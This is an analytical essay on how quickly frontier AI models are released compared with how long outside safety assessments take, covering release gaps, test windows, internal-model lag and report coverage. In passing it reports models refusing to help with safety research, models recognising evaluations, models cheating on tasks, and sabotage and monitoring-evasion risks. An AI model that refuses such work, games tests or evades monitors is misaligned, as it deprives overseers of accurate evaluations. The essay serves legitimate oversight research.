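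Similar ability doesn't imply similar safeguards either. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both got 70–75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests built from those questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry questions were only a stand-in for a full test of ability. Even so, the gap in compliance is large enough to justify testing safeguards separately from ability.

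After the new tests, the developer has to rebuild its safety argument. If 4.1 solves 38% of the hacking tasks, it is still below the threshold, but the margin has shrunk from 30 points to 12. If a better scaffold can add about 10 points, as AISI's did, the remaining margin is about 2. The old argument may have worked only because 4.0 was so far below the threshold. If so, the developer can't carry its conclusion over to 4.1.

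OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial re-assessment of this kind. For AI research, OpenAI relied on the model's similarity to the July version, but a claim of similarity also needs evidence, preferably from a quick test.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with several parts. One part rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models, another on the training processes behind the models the report covers, and a third on an alignment assessment of those models. A point release with new training would affect the second and third. The first could carry over, and another release without incident might even strengthen it, unless the new training was unlike anything Anthropic had done before. Claims about monitoring inside the company would need new evidence only if the monitoring or the model's ability to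 evade it had changed.

Sometimes a conclusion holds even though the original evidence for it was inadequate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research in any field, and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the verdict because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. A developer that wanted to carry the verdict over to the next model would have to cite this later evidence, but the absence of public reports is weak evidence about a model that has just come out.

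A developer can also try to decide in advance which findings will carry over to new models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves work if the scope is narrow and easy to check, but if it is vague, a developer could keep concluding that its new models fall within it.

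### Arguments that update, and findings that lapse

Marking premises by hand takes time, and people have to remember to do it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose software that does part of the work. They borrow two ideas from self-driving cars. They write the safety argument in a form that a computer can check for gaps, and they attach measurable indicators to its claims, each with a limit. When an indicator passes its limit, the software marks the claim, and everything that depends on it, for review. They demonstrate this on a safety case about hacking.

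In the example above, the indicators might be the score on the hacking tasks, the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and the best score that any openly available model gets on the same tasks. The developer could update the last two every month, without waiting for a release, and so also catch results that go out of date while the model stays the same. But the system can monitor only the premises that somebody has written down. It wouldn't have warned OpenAI about GPT-4o's sycophancy, because nobody had set up a measurement for it. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first argument has to be right.

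Some proposals for auditing AI developers go further and would let a finding lapse on a set date, or after a set change, unless someone renews it by showing that it still holds. This would shift the burden of proof, since under most current rules an old result stands until someone shows that it has failed. Outsiders can also easily check whether a date has passed, but choosing the date is hard because results go out of date at such different rates.

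Evaluators already use a modest version, in which they state the period a finding covers and leave readers to decide how far it extends. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16. Anthropic's Risk Reports also give coverage dates. Neither METR's dates nor Anthropic's require anyone to renew the findings.

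### When small steps add up

The weakness of partial re-assessment is that updates too small to matter individually can add up to a large change. Suppose a developer treats a gain of up to 5 points on the hacking tasks as negligible, and each point release gains 4. Version 4.0 solved 20%, so the sixth release after it solves 44%. Every version passes the comparison with its predecessor, but the last is 6 points from the danger threshold. Noise in the tests can also hide steps this small.

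The developer can avoid much of the problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The second update would then be 8 points above version 4.0 and fail the comparison. The Code of Practice seems to intend this, since it requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. But it is unclear whether a model that lawfully skipped outside evaluation because it resembled an earlier one has "completed" the process and can serve as the next reference. If it can, a signatory could build a chain of models, each compared only with the one before. The AI Office could prevent this by ruling that such a model can't serve as a reference.

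A fixed reference doesn't help with changes that the chosen benchmarks don't measure, or with small changes that matter only in combination. OpenAI tentatively blamed such a combination for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The best remedy is to repeat the full set of tests periodically and question every premise, including those that no update appeared to affect. Anthropic's 2024 rule about accumulated improvements had this purpose, and its Risk Reports can serve the same purpose if the company re-examines its old claims in each one.

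There is some evidence that outside reviewers catch changes that gradual steps conceal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 by then.

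## How often new frontier models are released

Whether an evaluator can finish before a model is superseded depends on how soon the developer releases the next one. Estimates of the time between releases in 2026 range from a few days to about eleven weeks, mostly because people count different things. Some count every company's releases together, some follow one company's line of models, and others count only the models that take the overall lead.

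### Every company's releases together

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter article, lists 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ending with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. It counts a family of models launched on one day as one release. Across all seven companies, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

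A pooled gap is much shorter than any one company's gap because release rates add together. If four companies each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 15 days on average. If four more companies join them at the same pace, a new model appears every 7.5 days, although no company has sped up. For this reason, Segreto calls the pooled figure "largely a composition effect."

New entrants account for at most half of the increase in the pooled release rate since 2024, though. By Segreto's figures, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. Together the two companies went from one release every 55 days to one every 16, which made up about half of the increase. The rest came from the other five companies, some of which may also have sped up.

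The result also depends on which companies are counted. Segreto notes that including Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax would shrink the gaps further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a longer list that covers those companies and many small models. That list has new models on 38 dates between January 27 and July 16, 2026, an average of 4.6 days apart.

Segreto's pool also seems incomplete. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch dates Meta's Muse Spark to April 8, 2026, and scores it above every model Moonshot had released by then.

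If the pooled trend continued, a new frontier model would be released every day by about 2029 or 2030. Extending each company's own trend, Segreto gets 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI, while the gap between Google's releases widened in 2026. Segreto is skeptical of all these dates. Part of the recent speed-up came from companies replacing annual flagships with smaller, more frequent updates, a change they can make only once.

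The pooled gap between releases matters to an organization such as AISI that tests models from many companies, but it is nearly useless to a firm that wants to know when the one model it uses will have a successor.

### One company's line

That firm needs to know the time between successive models in the same line. The table below uses Epoch's release dates up to July 2026 and the September 22 releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The last column gives the change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.

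| Model | Release | Days since the previous model | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 | +3.9 |
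| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22, 2026 | 75 | – |

The median gap between releases is 73 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 and 77 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Each median comes from only five gaps, so including or excluding one model can change it substantially. The GPT list leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. Its name ties it to OpenAI's coding product, which is a reason to treat it as a side branch, but it had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out. Including it splits an 84-day gap into gaps of 56 and 28 days and lowers the GPT median to about 52 days.

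The gaps between Opus releases have shrunk, but not steadily. The first three averaged 86 days and the next four averaged 57, with the shortest in spring 2026. Opus 5.5 still appears to be the newest Opus model, which would make the current gap at least 74 days as of December 5. Leaving out unfinished gaps like this one makes releases look more frequent than they are, because longer gaps are more likely to be unfinished when the count is made.

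The gaps between OpenAI's releases barely shrank until the autumn. The first three in the table averaged 70 days, and the next three averaged 67. Two more Sol models then followed GPT-6 Sol by late November, so those two gaps averaged less than 35 days. Two gaps aren't enough to show that this faster pace will last.

It isn't always clear which model is the successor, either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at least two weeks before GPT-6 Sol, so counting Astra as the replacement for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a gap of at most 61 days instead of 75. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 12 days after Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored almost 5 points higher. A company that wanted Anthropic's most capable model would have had to switch lines that day, while one that stayed with Opus would not have had to change models until July 24.

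This also explains why Segreto's figure for Anthropic is so low. Epoch lists six main Anthropic releases between February 5 and June 30, 2026: three Opus models, two Sonnet models and Fable 5. They came an average of 29 days apart, the same as Segreto's figure, but the Opus models came 70 and 42 days apart. A company-wide average combines several lines of models, just as an industry-wide average combines several companies.

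### Time at the top

The third rule counts only releases that set a new record. Epoch AI measured how long each model had the highest ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead since early 2024 has been about seven weeks.

Nearly all of the fall in lead length happened at once, when GPT-4 lost its lead, and the typical lead has stayed about the same since. The data Epoch used in September 2026 contain 16 completed leads between February 2024 and June 2026. The first eight have a median of 47.5 days and the last eight a median of 48. Very short and very long leads have both become rarer.

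The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times and cites this as a sign of much fiercer competition. That somewhat overstates the competition, because 8 of the 17 changes in the September data replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI held the lead for 180 days, from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with four different models.

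Epoch ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase as a new lead, even one well inside the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, which can change the record of which model led and for how long. In the version Epoch used for its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September version, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead therefore lasted 47 days in the September version and longer in the earlier one. Release dates can change too. The September data put Gemini 2.5 Pro's release on March 31, 2025, which would lengthen o1's lead from 98 days to 104.

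How long a model remains the most capable matters for safety arguments that compare it with other models. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol depended partly on the model not being far ahead of others. An evaluator who relies on such a comparison should expect a different model to be leading within about two months.

### Version numbers and the size of a step

A model's version number doesn't show when it came out or how much it improved. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 46 days after GPT-4.5. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025 without changing the number. Anthropic also kept the number when it updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, although the new version scored 4.3 points higher than the June version. It gave Opus 4.7 a new number when the model scored about 1 point higher than Opus 4.6.

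A new whole version number doesn't guarantee a large improvement either. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Opus 4.8, a smaller gain than Opus 4.5 made over 4.1 or Opus 4.6 made over 4.5. Anyone who used the first digit to decide which models needed a full safety assessment would have picked the wrong ones.

It is better to measure the step directly, by scoring both models on the same tests and comparing the difference with the uncertainty. Epoch gives a 90% interval for each score. The intervals for Opus 4.6 (153.3 to 156.6) and Opus 4.7 (154.1 to 157.7) mostly overlap, so the apparent gain could be noise, whereas the intervals for Opus 4.1 (142.3 to 146.2) and Opus 4.5 (148.0 to 152.7) don't overlap.

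The size of a step also has to be judged against the time since the previous release. According to Epoch, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a model that arrives 73 days after its predecessor should gain about 2.8 points, and one that arrives after 8 days about 0.3. If a company halves the time between releases and progress continues at the same rate, each step will be half as large. More frequent releases would then require more assessments but wouldn't make the danger grow faster.

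The two lines in the table are close to this rate. Anthropic gained 18.6 points in the 428 days from Opus 4 to Opus 5, about 16 a year. OpenAI gained 11.1 points in the 336 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 12 a year. The Decoder describes recent jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the early reasoning models. The September data support this comparison for the early reasoning models, since o1-mini and o1 each gained more than 6 points and later leaders typically gained about 2. But the leaders of spring 2024, just before the reasoning models, gained about 1 point each.

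Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. If a company improves its models by a steady 14 points a year but releases only once a year, its newest public model is on average 7 points behind what it could release. If it starts releasing every 52 days, the average gap drops to about 1 point, so its customers see about 6 points of extra progress even though its research has not sped up.

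Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) accounts for release frequency by drawing a straight line between successive record-setting models and reading off a score for every day. Epoch also tried three other ways of preparing the data, including one that used only mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On three of its four measures (METR's time horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests), progress had sped up whichever method Epoch used, so more frequent releases alone don't explain the acceleration.

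The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. The measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. An evaluator worried about biological weapons or deception should measure the step on tests of those things, because a small gain in the ECI could accompany a large gain on those tests, or the reverse.

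Segreto prefers the time horizon to benchmark scores because it has no obvious ceiling. If it doubles about every seven months, as Segreto reports, a model released 73 days after its predecessor should manage tasks about 27% longer. The time horizon is a sensible measure of the improvement from one model to the next, but it is becoming difficult to use. In June, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

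### Models that staff use before customers

All these intervals start on the day of public release, but a developer's staff get the model earlier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the step from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch's list of scored models doesn't include. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months.

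Before that, Anthropic's scores had risen by about 15.7 points a year, so 8 points is roughly six months of progress at the old rate, somewhat less than stated in the article's title. Anthropic estimates that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6. The second estimate is based on very few models.

The best public evidence about the lag between internal and public models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. A chart in the report compares Anthropic's public models with internal versions, which METR dated by when most employees could use them.

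In the blog post *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public one from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back Fable. Both figures are approximate because they come from a chart.

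Dividing the lead in points by the rate of progress gives the lead in time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, the current one is about 30, and a 5-point lead equals about two months. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other analysis choices, which would put the lead between six weeks and three and a half months.

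The last two completed gaps between Anthropic's Opus releases were 57 and 60 days, about as long as its internal lead. When Anthropic releases a model, its staff may therefore already be using one about as capable as the next public model, and an outside evaluator who starts work that day may be testing a model that Anthropic's staff have already replaced.

This matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone has finished evaluating it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, for which testing before sale works well because the main risk is to the buyer. AI developers need a safety result from the first day of internal use.

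The lag also changes how much time evaluators have. Suppose a company gives its staff a new model every 60 days and releases each model to customers 60 days after that. An evaluator who gets a model when staff do has 120 days before its successor is public, while one who waits for the public release has 60. But the first evaluator's result covers the company's newest internal model for only the first 60 days, because staff then get the successor.

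Some internal models never reach the public, so they have no release date to count from. Anthropic's August risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, speculates that it might be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic might consider it too capable or dangerous to release. A lag calculated only from models that were later released would miss such cases. Evaluators can include them by testing the models companies use internally, as METR did in early 2026, when four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

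Brinton proposes a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. The internal and public dates would then be the same, and outsiders could see what the company was working with. But the rule would also encourage companies to release models sooner so that they could use them.

Segreto argued that release gaps would need a new cause to halve again, such as research that automates itself. METR's guess that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, bears on this, though METR is very unsure of the figure. So far Anthropic seems to have turned its faster progress into larger steps as well as shorter gaps. It gained 7.0 points in the 186 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 (about 14 a year) and 11.6 points in the 242 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 (about 18 a year).

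Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors move faster. Developers routinely announce when customers can use a model, but outsiders usually have to wait for a report like METR's to learn when staff got it.

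## How long a safety assessment takes, and whether it finishes in time

Anthropic and OpenAI have typically replaced the newest model in their main lines after about 73 days. An outside assessment can inform people for most of that time only if it is quick or the evaluators get the model well before its release. The test window is the time an evaluator has with a model before its release or the reporting deadline. Published windows mostly range from a few days to three weeks, but the most thorough assessments take months.

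### The time outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a newsletter post by miclchen, is the most convenient list of test windows. It quotes system cards and testers' own reports up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors, though its entry for AISI's test of Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's system card. The last two columns below are calculated from the published dates and durations, and the weekday counts are approximate.

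| Model | Tester | Test window | Weekdays | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 5 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | 5 | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | – |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | 11 | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Under a week | 5 at most | 7 |
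| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 21 |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. None of the testers in the table had that long. METR came closest, with about three-quarters of that time for GPT-5, while AISI had 15% for Opus 4.6. The median window was between five and six weekdays.

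Evaluators can't use all of their early access for testing if the developer wants time to consider the results before release. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before release, and had preliminary results on August 1, six days before release. An evaluator who needs 20 business days of testing must therefore get the model earlier than METR did.

The list includes only disclosed windows, so it may not represent the industry. The parties also count time differently. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI counted 15 days, while METR said its work lasted three weeks, perhaps because METR included analysis and writing.

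Whether a week is enough depends on the kind of test. AISI described three tiers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that include manual work, such as developing new attacks, take another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full teams of experts and sometimes human trials, take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

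The models that most need a thorough assessment therefore take the longest to assess. Even if the first two tiers take a week each and the third takes three, the sequence takes five weeks. An evaluator with a one-week window might get a worrying automated result on the last day and have no time to investigate. AISI called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and its estimates predate February 2025.

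### Models of late 2026

For the newest models, publication dates are a better guide than stated durations. METR stated how long it tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol thirteen days before the model's general release. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its report on Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released the model.

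AISI's access was less consistent. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its September model with looser safeguards, from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that the findings were consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its results more than three weeks after release.

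AISI was testing Anthropic's models again by November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections on tests by METR and AISI in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. An evaluator that can't test one model but can test the next may lack a baseline, which makes the two harder to compare.

### What fits into a few days

Two outside groups tested Claude Opus 4.6 for misaligned behavior, and only one reached a conclusion. AISI used its three working days to test whether the model would sabotage safety research if it worked inside an AI company, and found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

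AISI could do this quickly because it already had the scenarios and results from the two older models. It acknowledged that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and only one path to harm, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident it wouldn't be caught. Testing for rare behavior takes many more runs, and testing for other harms takes new scenarios.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on January 24, twelve days before release, and another on January 26. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. In Anthropic's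 system card, Apollo warned readers not to treat its testing as evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

Apollo was right to say so, because a company could easily have presented the preliminary result, "no egregious misalignment", as an outside endorsement. AISI also had to deal with a model that could recognize tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A tester who relied on the model's comments would therefore have underestimated how well it could recognize tests.

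A longer testing window doesn't guarantee a precise result. METR's estimate of the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Running the same tasks for another week would probably not have narrowed either range much, because METR needed long tasks on which the model couldn't cheat. Building and checking such tasks can easily take longer than the testing window, so evaluators have to start before the model exists.

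### The version that testers had

Evaluators who start earlier usually test an earlier version of the model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. AISI tested early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. However, METR had the final checkpoint for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results from an early version of a model can still be useful even if the final version differs. AISI mainly tested a snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. A short check of this kind lets evaluators do most of their work on an early version, provided the final one differs only slightly. If the developer adds a new round of safety training in the last week, the evaluator may have to repeat nearly everything.

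Safeguards are particularly likely to change late, because developers fix the weaknesses that testers find. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. AISI's test led to the fix, but it described a system that OpenAI no longer planned to release. An evaluator needs a second testing window after the fix, even a short one, to assess the released product.

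In its own tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot of Opus 4.6, and it later did the same for Opus 4.7. This reduces the risk that the final model is more dangerous than the tests showed, because it would have to outscore every earlier snapshot. The method doesn't work for tests of behavior, where a late change could make the model behave worse without making it more capable.

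### Assessments that take months

Human uplift trials are the slowest common tests. Evaluators give people a task related to a dangerous activity, let some use the AI model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare the results. AISI considers these trials important for interpreting other tests, but too slow to run on every dangerous subject.

Developers have quicker versions of these assessments. In two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to produce a report with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

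An exercise like this fits into a test window because it is done entirely on a computer. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, however, the comparison with unaided work comes from graders' estimates and participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a control group's results. The exercise also measures what experts can write, not what a novice can do in a laboratory.

Short trials can also give odd results. In Anthropic's expert trial of Opus 4.6, participants scored slightly lower and made slightly more critical errors than others had with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was better on a set of biology tasks. The newer model might be a less helpful assistant, or the trial might be too small to detect the difference. A larger trial would help settle the question but would take longer.

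To find out whether a model helps novices carry out laboratory work, evaluators have to have novices do the work. Suppose recruitment, training and safety approval take four weeks, the laboratory phase eight, and grading and analysis four. The trial would take 16 weeks, or 112 days. An evaluator could complete recruitment, training and approval before the model arrives, which would leave 84 days. More staff could speed up the grading but not the growth of cells in the laboratory phase.

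Reports that assemble many kinds of evidence are also slow to produce. The table below gives some examples, with each model's age when the report came out.

| Report | Published | Age of the model | Had the developer already released a newer version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 30, 2024 | At least 4 months | Yes |
| METR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 4, 2025 | At least 5 weeks | No |
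| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4 | Late October 2025 | About 159 days | Yes |
| The same report, for Claude Opus 4.1 | Late October 2025 | About 84 days | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 | March 12, 2026 | 35 days | No |

Part of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, it promised to publish a separate report on sabotage soon afterward. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* draws on the alignment tests done before release, so the company had to run those tests before it could finish the report. METR then needed the report before it could review it. Foxxe Labs' news item *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* dates METR's review to March 12, five weeks after customers began using the model.

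METR's model reports have become more timely. Its GPT-4o report came out 86 days after the model's release, and by the time it reported on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic had replaced that version with another of the same name. It has since published reports on release day for models including GPT-5 and Opus 5.5. METR needed the developers' cooperation to start work on these reports before release.

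Academic studies usually start after release and have no deadline tied to the next model. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and published in 2026, at least 147 days after its release and at least 49 days after OpenAI superseded it. Vasilyev's study of chatbots lasted only 30 days, but Anthropic superseded one of the tested models, Claude Opus 5, on the tenth day. Journal peer review can add many months.

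### How much of a model's time a report covers

Suppose an assessment takes *d* days of work. The evaluators get the model *a* days before release, and the developer releases the next model in the line *g* days after this one. The evaluators then finish *d* − *a* days after release. If they publish at once, the share of the model's time as the newest in its line for which the report is available is:

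cover = 1 − (*d* − *a*) / *g*

If a safety assessment takes no longer than the early access period, the report is ready by the model's release and covers 100% of the time until the successor comes out. If the assessment takes at least as long as the early access period plus the gap between the two releases, the successor is out by the time the report is ready, and the report covers none of that time.

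If releases are 73 days apart and evaluators get seven days of early access, a seven-day assessment is finished by release and covers the whole gap. A 28-day assessment (20 business days) is finished 21 days after release and covers the remaining 71% of the gap (1 − 21/73). An 80-day assessment is not finished until the next release, so it covers none of the gap. The next table shows the same calculation for other values.

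| Work | No early access | 7 days' early access | 28 days' early access | 7 days' early access, successor after 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 81% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 28 days | 62% | 71% | 100% | 40% |
| 56 days | 23% | 33% | 62% | 0% |
| 84 days | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The first three columns of percentages assume a 73-day gap. The last column assumes a gap close to OpenAI's recent pace, as the two gaps after GPT-6 Sol averaged less than 35 days. At that pace, the results of an assessment as long as the EU's Code recommends would be available for less than half of the time that the model was the newest, unless the developer gave evaluators more than a week's head start.

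The formula depends only on the difference between *d* and *a*, so a week of extra early access helps as much as finishing the assessment a week sooner. Extra access is probably often easier, because it takes the developer some preparation and a little computing, while cutting a week from the work may mean leaving out a test. However, a much earlier version of the model may not be a good stand-in for the final one.

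Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus for 70 days. METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of the model came out 35 days into that period, so it was available for half of it. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came out about 84 days after Opus 4 was superseded, so it was available for none of that model's time as the newest Opus. The report also covered Opus 4.1, which had 27 of its 111 days as the newest Opus remaining, or 24%.

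But customers kept using those models. Opus 4 was in service for 389 days, so 59% of its service life remained when the report came out. For Opus 4.1, 77% remained. The report was directly relevant to anyone who used either model through Anthropic's API that winter. The same formula gives the cover of a model's service life, with the length of service in place of *g*.

A model with a short service life can be replaced before its safety assessment finishes. An 80-day assessment with seven days of early access finishes 73 days after release. At that point, 81% of Opus 4's service life would remain, but none of Gemini 4 Argon's, because Google will start redirecting requests for that model after only 63 days of service.

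Cover also has limits as a measure. A report that appears 21 days after release can't affect the decision to release the model, however much of the later period it covers. To affect that decision, an assessment has to finish before release, early enough for the developer to act on it. The first weeks may also matter more than later ones, because people outside the company are trying the model for the first time and the developer is still finding faults in its safeguards.

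The formula also leaves out any delay between finishing the work and publishing it. A developer's review of the text, like the one METR agreed to for GPT-5.6 Sol, adds to *d*.

Cover does not measure the quality of the report. Seven days of shallow testing gets 100%, while 28 days of careful testing gets 71%. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 because rushed tests had failed to bring out models' full ability. An evaluator who cuts testing to raise the cover may give people wrong results sooner.

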